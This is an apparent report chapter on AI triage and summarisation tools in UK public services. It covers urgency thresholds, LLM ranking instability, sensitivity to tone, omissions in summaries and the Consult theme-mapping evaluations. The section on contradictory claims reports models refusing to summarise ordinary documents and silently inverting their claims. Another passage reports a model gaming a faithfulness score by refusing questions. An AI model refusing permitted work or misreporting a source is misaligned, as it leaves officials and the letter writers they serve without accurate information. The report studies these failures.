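A threshold implies a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let M be the harm of missing an urgent message and F the cost of a false alarm. If a message has probability p of being urgent, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is better to flag the message when

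p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an urgent case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent; if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1 percent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5 in 100 of the messages scored at 5 percent are urgent. The letter scanner's scores measure how well a sentence follows from a letter, so its developers can't use the formula without first checking the scores against real cases.

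DWP refers to "the chosen threshold" without saying who chose it. Its own data scientists and developers maintain the journal tool, so they probably did. For the letter scanner, a team made up mainly of Accenture staff did the work. A case manager can add or remove a flag on a single message but can't change the threshold. Lipsky would have recognised a policy in the case manager's old habit of answering the most alarming messages first, but that habit covered one person's caseload, while the threshold applies to 2 million messages a month. A senior official responsible for safeguarding could reasonably be asked to approve the threshold, after seeing a table like the one above with the department's real figures.

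### Who waits when staff are short

Ranking people does little harm when staff have time for everybody. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules for when they don't. Under a strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the available resources. Moon and Guha show that under a strict ranking, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as resources become scarce, even if the agency treats everyone within a category the same.

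In a hypothetical example, an office receives 1,000 letters one morning, and its software flags 100 as urgent. People who use English as a second language wrote 200 of the letters, and the software flags 10 of those, or 5 percent. It flags 90 of the other 800, or 11.25 percent. The other writers may have more emergencies, or the software may miss some of the second-language writers' emergencies because of their spelling.

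If staff can handle 500 letters that day, they deal with all the flagged ones and 44 percent of the rest, so about 47 percent of the second-language writers and about 51 percent of the others get a same-day answer. If an emergency elsewhere leaves staff time for only 100 letters, they handle just the flagged ones, and the shares fall to 5 and 11.25 percent. The other writers are then more than twice as likely as the second-language writers to get a same-day answer, although the software hasn't changed. If none of the second-language writers had a flag, none would get an answer that day.

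A weighted rule would reduce this disparity. If staff could handle 100 letters and kept 30 places for unflagged ones, the shares would be about 7 and 11 percent, but 30 people with flagged letters would wait. Under Moon and Guha's weighted rule, the ratio between the groups then stays the same as resources shrink further, unlike under the strict ranking.

In their deliberately simple model, people who miss out get nothing. At DWP they get an answer later, so the gap would appear in waiting times. VODG's *Two-Thirds of DWP Staff Don't Have Time to Handle Safeguarding Concerns Correctly* (2024) reports that two-thirds of the department's staff who answered a parliamentary committee's survey lacked time to handle safeguarding concerns properly. Sudden backlogs also happen. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reports that a cyber-attack disrupted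 Universal Credit accounts in late November 2026 and that they were back online by 3 December. An office could check for unequal delays by comparing how long different groups wait in ordinary weeks and during backlogs.

### Asking a language model who needs help most

Both DWP tools score each message separately. An office might find it simpler to ask a chatbot which of two letters is more urgent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) call this "vibe prioritization" in *Street-Level AI*. They tested it on homelessness services in St. Louis, where they had previously studied caseworkers' discretion.

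The researchers used questionnaires completed by 1,584 households between 2021 and 2024, covering single adults, families and young people. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, repeatedly compared two households and chose which should get the more intensive housing support. The models compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking, much like a league table that gives more credit for beating strong opponents. They then repeated the whole process.

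The two rankings from the same model often had little in common. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Llama's correlation was between 0.13 and 0.25, depending on the type of household. DeepSeek's ranged from 0.48 for single adults down to 0.03 for young people, so a young person's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the office used. The models' rankings also barely matched the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

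These results have two weaknesses as a test of the models. The instructions asked which household to prioritise for housing but didn't say that St. Louis gives priority to the most vulnerable, so the models had to guess the rule. The official scores are also an unreliable standard. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models predicted caseworkers' decisions much better than chance. For single adults, the main official score did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.62 for Llama.

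In a second experiment, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with 458 online workers. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to give the better housing to the household at lower risk, as many of the online workers had. Only GPT-3.5 consistently favoured the household at higher risk. Favouring lower risk is a defensible way to get the most from scarce housing, but it is the opposite of the local rule.

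"Urgent" is ambiguous in the same way. One official might first answer the claimant in the greatest danger, while another might start with the claimant a quick reply would help most. A model asked to rank letters will use some mixture of the two criteria unless its instructions define urgency.

### Circular preferences

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for a cheap way to tell whether a model is fit to rank people at all. One warning sign is a circle. A model may put letter A ahead of letter B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, and then no order of the three agrees with all its answers. Any method that produces a ranking must ignore one of them. The researchers measure this with a statistic from 1940:

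consistency = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number of circles)

Five letters form ten possible groups of three, and at most five of those can be circles. A model that produces two circles has a consistency of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The other measure, stability, is how closely two separate runs agree.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. One that followed a new random order in each run would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would change completely between runs. The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on 500 emergency-room visits. Llama had the fewest circles on all four sets of data, and Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four. An office that checked only one measure would have chosen Llama or Qwen depending on which measure it checked.

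An office can easily run the test by having the model compare every pair in a set of 30 cases, which takes 435 comparisons. If the results contain many circles, where A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, the judgments themselves are unreliable and collecting more will not help. If there are few circles but the rankings still change between runs, the model probably needs to compare more pairs. Too few comparisons may also explain part of the instability in the 2025 study, where the model compared only some of the pairs in each run.

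A model that always put people in alphabetical order would score perfectly on both measures, so passing the test doesn't make a ranking fair or correct. The experiments also used small models that were already old by late 2026, because confidential records had to stay on the researchers' own machines. Larger models may rank more consistently, but many public bodies face the same limits on where their data can go. DWP's journal tool can't produce circular rankings, because it gives every message a number and the same message always gets the same number.

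### How spelling and tone change the answer

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the way patients write affects the medical advice models give. The researchers rewrote patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, such as adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or "colourful" language with slang and exaggeration. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or have a test or referral.

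Colourful language had the largest effect, shifting the advice on managing at home by 12.9 percentage points compared with the original messages. Typos shifted it by 7.0 points and extra spaces by 6.4. The changes tended to make the models advise patients to stay at home, including some who needed care. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Gourabathina told MIT News (*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*) that wrongly keeping a patient away is much more harmful than an unnecessary visit.

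A later paper by the same group, *Sense and Sensitivity*, found errors in the other direction: the five models it tested were more likely than ten doctors to recommend unnecessary care, and even more so when the wording changed. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view on 91.7 percent of the original messages, slightly more often than individual doctors did. That figure fell by about 10 points when the messages used colourful language.

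A more dramatic message may really describe a sicker patient, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the rewriting. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. The models' losses are harder to dismiss than the doctors' steadiness, which is partly a result of how the cases were selected.

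The two studies used different models and different standards for the right answer, which may be why the errors point in opposite directions. An office can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution when a letter is badly written. If the model gives too much weight to emotional language, people who write calmly will wait longer, and if it gives too little, frightened people will.

A phrase-based tool such as DWP's can miss an important phrase because of one typing error, but an angry tone doesn't affect it unless the angry words are on its list. A language model is more likely to recognize "no fod" as "no food", but also more likely to be influenced by the message's tone. Replacing a phrase-based tool with a language model would therefore change who is missed, even if overall recall stayed the same.

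Before it switches, an office can estimate how many people's place in the queue depends on their writing style. It could take 200 messages whose urgency its specialists have agreed on, rewrite each with typos, in a flat tone and in an agitated tone, and count how many cross the threshold in each direction. Messages close to the threshold will cross it most often.

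## Summarising one request: how the ask is lost or changed

Unlike a label, which tells an official where a letter belongs, a summary can replace the letter. An official who works only from the summary will not see what the model left out or changed. The most serious loss is the ask, meaning what the writer wants the public body to do or answer, as distinct from the letter's topic or tone.

Some British caseworkers already start from summaries. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. According to *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on the service's official record, DBS now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral that arrives through its online portal. About 16 people triage roughly 1,200 cases a month. They still review the evidence and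 make every decision, and each point in the summary cites its source document. DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but has published no accuracy figure.

### Two measures of a good summary

A summary is faithful when the source supports everything in it. An omission is something that the reader needed and the summary lacks. Each has its own measure:

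faithfulness = claims in the summary that the letter supports ÷ all claims in the summary

coverage = key points in the letter that the summary keeps ÷ all key points in the letter

Faithfulness in a summary is like precision in a sorting tool, and coverage is like recall. Evaluators usually score the two separately. For instance, the scoring guide in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) rates a news summary out of five on each.

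The tenant's letter about the damp bedroom has about eight key points: the damp has come back, there is mould, her son sleeps in the room, his asthma is getting worse, she wants the wall repaired, she wants it done by 15 January, the family does not want to move, and the boy has just settled at school. Three possible summaries score as follows.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
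| Tenant reports recurrent damp in bedroom and requests repair. | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 2 of 8 = 0.25 |
| Damp has returned, with mould, in the room where the tenant's son sleeps, making his asthma worse. She asks the council to repair the flat by 15 January. | 6 of 6 = 1.00 | 6 of 8 = 0.75 |
| Damp has returned, with mould, in the room where the tenant's son sleeps, making his asthma worse. She asks the council to replace the flat by 15 January. | 5 of 6 = 0.83 | 5 of 8 = 0.63 |

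The one-line summary is perfectly faithful but leaves out the asthma that makes the case an emergency. Writing "replace" for "repair" lowers the score only slightly on either measure, but it turns the woman's request for a repair into one for rehousing, even though she wrote that she did not want to move. Both measures count every point equally, so an office should separately record whether the summary preserves the request.

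Scoring a model only on faithfulness rewards it for writing as little as possible. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), researchers told models not to make anything up when answering questions about long documents. With this instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini scored close to perfect on faithfulness where it failed to find the answers, because a model that refuses every question never states anything false.

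Another weakness of coverage is that somebody must decide what the key points are. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital summaries, counts a sentence in the patient's notes as omitted if a clinician would probably have included its content and the summary does not cover it. But people and models disagree about what belongs in a summary. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models graded how much individual details of a medical consultation mattered. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, using written grading rules on a larger set of details, reached 0.66.

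A council could write similar rules for letters, requiring every summary to include the request, any deadline, anyone at risk and anything the writer does not want. Whoever wrote those rules would then decide what a summary must include, which each clerk used to decide alone.

### Seven ways to get a letter wrong

These invented examples show the main types of error.

| Error | Letter | Summary |
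|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | My son's asthma is worse since the damp came back. | Son in hospital with asthma. |
| Dropped condition or deadline | I can pay £40 a month if you call off the bailiffs. | Offers to pay £40 a month. |
| Softened tone | I can't get up the stairs any more. | Has some difficulty with stairs. |
| Hardened tone | I wondered if someone could look at the fine again. | Demands cancellation of fine. |
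| Topic in place of ask | Who decided to close the library, and when? | Writes about the library closure. |
| Several asks merged | Please mend the lift and refund our service charge for June. | Wants lift problem resolved. |
| Overgeneralisation | The carer missed two visits in October. | Carer does not turn up. |

Anyone who compares the hospital summary with the letter should notice the mistake, because it is written in the summary. The library and lift summaries contain nothing false, but an official who relied on them might send a leaflet about library services, or mend the lift and close the case without paying the refund.

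The bailiff example falls between these kinds of error. The letter does offer £40 a month, but only if the condition is met. The council could accept the £40, send the bailiffs anyway, and treat the first missed payment as a broken promise.

### From invention to omission

Early research focused on invented content, or hallucination. Falke and colleagues in 2019 and Maynez and colleagues in 2020 produced collections of news articles and summary sentences that became tests. A system reads an article and a sentence and decides whether the article supports the sentence, so a sentence that is true but misses the point of the article would pass. Developers still use these tests. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, includes 400 items from one collection and 1,250 from the other.

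The best-known government trial took place in early 2024. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had Amazon Web Services test Llama 2 on five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Staff summarised the same submissions. Assessors who did not know that a machine had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81 percent of the available marks and the machine's 47 percent. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so its score does not show how well a tool that a council might buy today would perform. The design is still worth copying, because assessors compared human and machine summaries of the same documents and judged whether they included what ASIC needed.

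More recent audits suggest that omissions have become more common than hallucinations in several medical tasks. Lin and colleagues cite one in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In another, 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of notes written by "AI scribes", tools that listen to a consultation and draft the record, in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors.

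The main type of error depends on the task. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. A model may add background when explaining a trial to a patient, and might do the same when explaining a letter to an official who doesn't know the case. Giving the models extra medical knowledge raised the automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

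Invented details also still reach official records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in 2025, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The charity CARE (2026), citing the Institute's research, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that the tools had put mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts into people's records. Many of the staff also reported saving a lot of time, according to Social Work Today. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. Transcription tools can also mishear speech, which is not a risk with a typed letter.

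Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes invented a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. Medical notes normally have an examination section, and the tools had filled it with the patient's account of their symptoms. A council could cause the same problem by giving its model a template with a box for "desired outcome". A good template should let the model leave the box empty if the writer has not stated one.

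Human summaries are also poor. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes, from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes turned a doctor's tentative remark about "a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The comparison was strict, since a good note can leave out much of a conversation, but a council should not assume that its clerks' notes were complete.

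### The same needs in softer words

A summary can change how serious a person's situation looks without getting any fact wrong. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether this happens more to women, using 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London council wrote between 2010 and 2020. A model copied each description, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith".

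Four models then summarised both versions at six different length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, any consistent difference came from the summariser. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women. Gemma, a Google model also released in 2024, used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8 percent more about mental health. It wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men.

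Some pairs differed far more than these averages. Gemma described one man as having been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but summarised the same record for a woman as "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man as "unable to access the community", while the woman with the same record was described as "able to manage her daily activities" despite her mobility and memory problems. An official comparing those two summaries would probably visit the man first.

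Rickman searched the records and the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms to find out whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women. The models added a term missing from the record only 18 times in almost 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came mainly from omission. A check that looked only for unsupported claims would have passed most of these summaries.

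Rickman did not test whether the wording changed anyone's care, although the summaries plausibly influence how urgent a case seems. Both of the newer models are small and date from 2024. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, it is unclear which models councils use. Since one model showed the gap and another did not, a council cannot learn much from a general claim that AI is biased or fair. It could repeat the experiment on its own system by swapping the genders in a few hundred old letters and counting how often the summaries of each version keep the request, the deadline and the health problem.

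### How a single complaint becomes a general one

People who write to a council usually describe particular events, and the details often determine what the council should do. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied how models lose details that limit a claim. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, checking whether a model had turned a finding about certain people into a statement about a whole category, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

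All three would matter in a letter. "The boiler was off for nine days and I would like compensation" could become "boiler is off", and the council would send a plumber to fix a boiler that already works. "The last repair didn't hold" could become "requests a new repair", although the tenant may want her money back. A complaint about one rude receptionist could become a complaint about "staff attitudes", which is too vague to investigate.

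Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did, as did 89 of Llama 3.3's. Most newer models overgeneralised more than older ones. The Claude models' summaries stayed closest to the originals and did not differ significantly from them.

For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20 percent of the expert summaries drew a broad conclusion, about 55 percent of the models' summaries would.

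Telling models to avoid inaccuracies raised the number of broad summaries from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have backfired, as telling people not to think of something can, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was a more reliable remedy. A setting of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent compared with 0.7.

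The definition is strict, since a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts even if readers would draw the same conclusion. Scientific abstracts also differ greatly from angry emails. The finding about prompts is still useful to anyone writing instructions for a summariser, because "be accurate" is an obvious instruction to add, and an office would discover its effect only by comparing summaries made with and without it.

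### Letters that contradict what the model has learned

Some writers believe things that a model's training treats as false or harmful. Suppose that a father writes:

> The new phone mast is giving my daughter headaches. I want to see the safety report and I want to know how to object to the next one.

The model might summarise this as "Writer wrongly believes that a phone mast is harming his daughter", which adds a judgement about his belief and drops both requests. An official who disagrees with the father about masts still has to send him the report if he is entitled to it.

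In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models alter such claims. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of an institution announcing a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim. One claim agreed with what models generally treat as true, and the other contradicted it. A model that summarised faithfully would score the same on both documents. The FaithGap is the difference between the two scores.

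All 22 model versions tested reported agreeable claims as written more often than other claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting about 99 percent of agreeable claims as written but only 66.7 percent of the others. Within a model family, larger models generally had larger gaps.

How a summary fails matters to an official at least as much as how often it fails. Sometimes a model weakened "confirmed" to "alleges", inserted a word such as "debunked", or added its own correction. Claude Sonnet declined to summarise 46.6 percent of the contradictory documents on safety-related subjects, but an official would notice a refusal and open the letter. The worst failure is silent inversion, where the summary reverses the document's claim without any sign of a change. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, did this for 46.9 percent of the contradictory safety-related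 documents.

Training explains much of this. Before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Tulu 3 inverted only 6.2 percent of those documents. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer, so the model learns to avoid repeating the claim. Instructions designed to prevent the problem did not eliminate it, and asking a model to reason step by step first often made it worse. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet's share of faithful summaries fell to 10.3 percent, partly because it treated documents as fiction or satire.

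Models may be better at attributing a claim when it comes from a private person, such as a father writing about a phone mast, than when it comes from a press release about a study. They were also much better with opinions. When simply asked for a summary, every model faithfully summarised at least 86.6 percent of the documents on historical, moral and political questions. Letters about tax policy should therefore be distorted less often than letters about vaccine injury or phone masts.

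Claude models did best in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, but a later Claude model had the largest gap here. Neither result alone is enough for an office to choose a summariser, so it needs to test the tool on its own post, including letters whose writers are probably wrong about the facts.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual automatic check splits the summary into single claims, and a second model decides whether the letter supports each one. For the summary with the wrong verb, the claims would include "the damp has returned", "her son sleeps in the room" and "she asks the council to replace the flat". Many checkers use the same method as the Department for Work and Pensions' letter scanner, treating each claim as a hypothesis about the letter. The letter does not support a request to replace the flat, so the check should catch the mistake.

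Splitting a summary into claims can itself cause errors. If the software splits "I can pay £40 a month if you call off the bailiffs" into two claims, a lenient checker may approve the offer without its condition. Asking the checker to quote the full sentence behind each claim would let an official see the "if".

This method starts from the summary, so it cannot find what the summary leaves out. The DBS tool checks that the retrieved evidence supports everything in its answers. Illingworth points out that a summary could miss a whole page of a referral and still pass, with working citations. The danger for DBS is that a case stops at triage because nothing in the summary suggested taking it further.

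Fox and colleagues tested whether a model can find a missing fact when simply asked. They took medical notes that they had checked against the consultation and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with a fact added or altered. They gave both versions to eight simple AI "judges", which differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they ran. Guessing would rate the flawed copy as worse than the original half the time. The judges rated it as worse 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact had been removed.

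In practice, an office has no perfect summary to compare with, so it needs the judge to flag a bad one on its own. One judge, told to check for completeness as well as accuracy, flagged 40 percent of the notes with an omission and 32 percent of the notes without one. Rewording the question mostly made judges flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a model asked whether anything is missing has nothing to examine, whereas an added sentence is on the page.

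They had more success when they changed the task. A model first listed the facts in the consultation, and then checked whether the note contained each one. In one version of this method, separate steps listed and checked the facts. It found 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the others. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure found 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Suppose that a council produces 1,000 summaries a week and that 100 of them lack something important. Then the single prompt would:

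- find about 37 of the 100 and miss 63
- wrongly flag about 56 of the other 900

A person would have to reread 93 letters to repair 37 summaries, which seems worth doing, but most of the incomplete summaries would still get through. Fox works for a company that sells evaluation tools, but the company's own judge scored only 52 percent on removed facts, barely better than guessing. The eight simple judges ran without extended reasoning, as many cheap checks do. A judge from another model family was somewhat better at flagging single notes.

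Lin and colleagues instead used clinicians' past summaries to decide which facts are important. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new patient, their software takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences and checks whether the AI summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggested omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 real omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance. The check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

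Councils may have the material for something similar, since some will hold years of letters alongside officials' notes on them. A model trained on these would copy the officials' blind spots. If they never wrote down that a tenant wanted to stay put, the model would learn to treat that wish as unimportant.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead tests a summary by changing the letter. To check whether a summary uses the deadline, the software would replace "15 January" with "15 March" and calculate how likely a model would be to write the same summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably does not depend on the date. The method distinguished omissions on four open models, but the wording of the source also affected its scores. Someone must also name the fact to test, and the software needs access to a model's probabilities, which commercial services often restrict.

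### Requests that the writer never states

All of these checks work from what is on the page, but some people never write down what they want. A man might write:

> My wife always dealt with the council tax. She died in August and I have had three letters with her name on them. I don't understand what they want.

The summary "Widower has received three council tax letters addressed to his late wife" is faithful and keeps nearly all the facts, but it contains no request because he didn't state one. An experienced clerk would see that he needs a bill in his own name, an apology and someone to explain what he owes, and would know that he may now qualify for the discount for people who live alone. If a model added this to the summary, a strict claim-by-claim check would mark it as unsupported. An office that tuned its summariser to score well on that check would therefore train it to leave out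 the most useful information.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found a similar limit in child welfare. Working with a large Canadian agency, they tested whether language models could follow a family's progress through caseworkers' notes. Each family had a written plan, with goals such as a parent learning to control his anger, and a model looked for notes relevant to those goals. The model could help signal progress or departures from the plan, but it missed developments that a caseworker could recognise only through social work training. Practitioners would have most wanted help with those developments.

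A summary could separately present the writer's sentence containing the request, copied exactly, the relevant facts, and a suggestion, labelled as the model's, of what the writer may need. Without that label, an official could mistake a guess for a request the widower never made. Copying the sentence would have preserved the tenant's "We do not want to move". The widower's letter has no such sentence, so that part of the summary would be left empty to signal that the official should open the letter or ring him.

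## Summarising thousands of responses at once

An official who doubts the summary of one letter can read the letter, but can't practically check a summary of 50,000 people's responses that way. Governments produce such summaries after public consultations, in which they invite anyone to comment on a proposal before they decide. UK central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, according to *Consult*, a government page about the software of that name. Sorting them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days.

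Officials usually begin by reading some of the answers and listing themes, such as "cost" or "safety". A team then reads every answer and records which themes it contains, a task called theme mapping. Ministers and the public mostly see the resulting counts. Departments often hire consultants for this analysis, at up to £100,000 per consultation, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

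Consult automates much of the process. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it and is testing it on a small number of live consultations. Departments join a waiting list because demand exceeds capacity. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout.

### How one answer becomes a number

Suppose that someone answers a question about reforming disability benefits:

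> I could probably manage part-time work, but only if I could get my benefit back straight away when it went wrong. It took my sister five months.

DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official record, describes how an early version using OpenAI's GPT-4o would handle this answer. The model first labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. This one is a conditional yes, so neither label fits it well. The software then puts answers with the same label into batches, and the model lists the themes in each batch. From a few answers like this one, it might produce the theme "getting benefits back quickly".

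Next, the model merges similar themes from all the batches into a much shorter list. "Getting benefits back quickly" could disappear into "fear of losing benefits". Another step removes wording that implies support or opposition, so the theme might become "security of benefits". Officials who work on the policy then review the list and can add, merge, split or rename themes before approving it. Finally, the model reads every answer again, assigns it any number of the approved themes and gives a reason for its choice.

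Officials see the results on a dashboard, which shows how often each theme appeared and lets them read the original answers. The writer's answer adds one to the count for "security of benefits". Her request for a quick way back onto her benefit reaches the policy team only if somebody opens her answer, or if enough people made the same request for it to keep its own theme.

Even so, having the model label each answer separately is better than asking a chatbot for one summary of everything, because an official can check any count by reading the answers behind it. Officials also control the list of themes, though the model drafts it.

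### Scotland: reasons that the tool missed

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as fillers. They belong to the Incubator, so the developers were evaluating their own product. Six reviewers divided the answers among themselves. They saw each answer with the tool's themes already ticked and changed any that seemed wrong.

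The reviewers did not change the tool's themes for 60 percent of answers, and the average F1 score was 0.76. Makinson and colleagues calculated this average by treating the reviewer's final choice as correct, scoring each answer and taking the mean. For example, if a reviewer chose themes A and C and the tool chose only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Two extra labels show what the tool missed. "Other" meant that an answer gave a reason no theme covered, and "No Reason Given" meant that it gave no clear reason. The tool used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The tool used "No Reason Given" 1,086 times and the reviewers used it 723 times, so the reviewers found something to record in at least 363 answers that the tool had marked as giving no reason.

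A respondent might write, "The clinic had closed by the time my face got infected, so there was nobody to complain to." If the tool's list of themes doesn't cover clinics that close, the tool may label this response "No Reason Given". In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given".

Not all of these were serious mistakes by the tool. Reviewers said they had also used "Other" for answers that were simply negative, and sometimes when they had overlooked an existing theme. People checked every answer in this test, so they could correct the errors. A department that can't check everything could start with the answers marked "No Reason Given". At the Scottish reviewers' median speed of 23 seconds an answer, reading all 1,086 of them would take about seven hours.

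When reviewers looked again at the answers they had marked "Other", they often found that the model's longer list of themes, before the final merging, had covered those answers. The officials signing off the shorter list at first saw only three sample answers per theme, which the Incubator later raised to ten. They found each round as difficult as the last and feared that they could not correct the list afterwards. In the end they thought they should have trusted the model's themes more and changed them less.

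The officials also made choices that depended on knowing the policy. One theme covered all "protected characteristics", the traits such as age and race on which equality law forbids discrimination. They split it into a theme for each characteristic because they needed that detail for their decision. The four people involved in sign-off probably shaped the final counts more than the six who checked individual answers, because the list of themes applied to every answer.

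Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors in the mapping matter little, because policy depends on which themes are most common and the rankings barely changed. They illustrate this with the question that had the fewest themes, where no theme moved more than one place. On that question, the tool assigned 318 answers to its most common theme and 277 to the second. After the reviewers' corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250, so a consultation report based on the tool's counts would have named the wrong theme as the most common concern. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

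### Pathways to Work: 125 reviewers

The largest published test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), on Pathways to Work, a DWP consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. For the evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions.

The review had two phases. In the first, a double review, two people independently checked the tool's themes for the same 1,000 answers to each question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second, a single review, one person checked each of up to 5,000 answers per question, 70,738 in total.

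In the single review, the reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged for 73 percent of answers, and F1 was 0.816. In the double review, the two reviewers ended up with identical themes for 65 percent of answers, and the F1 between them was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process. Agreement between people is a sensible benchmark because no theme mapping is objectively correct.

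The tool also did well on responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the scores. The table also includes answers people sent through a campaign website and a check the Incubator made after the Pathways to Work consultation closed.

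| Test | F1, tool and reviewer | F1, two reviewers or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work, main answers | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Pathways to Work, check after closing | 0.849 | not measured |
| Pathways to Work campaign, double review | about 0.46 and 0.42 | about 0.48 |
| Pathways to Work campaign, single review | about 0.86 | not measured |

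The government's announcement also gives a more flattering comparison for the Water Commission. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. But matching at least one of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. If a third group of experts agreed with each of the others 55 percent of the time, and with both at once 35 percent of the time, it would agree with at least one of them 55 + 55 − 35 = 75 percent of the time, despite being no better than they were.

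### Did the ticked boxes sway the reviewers?

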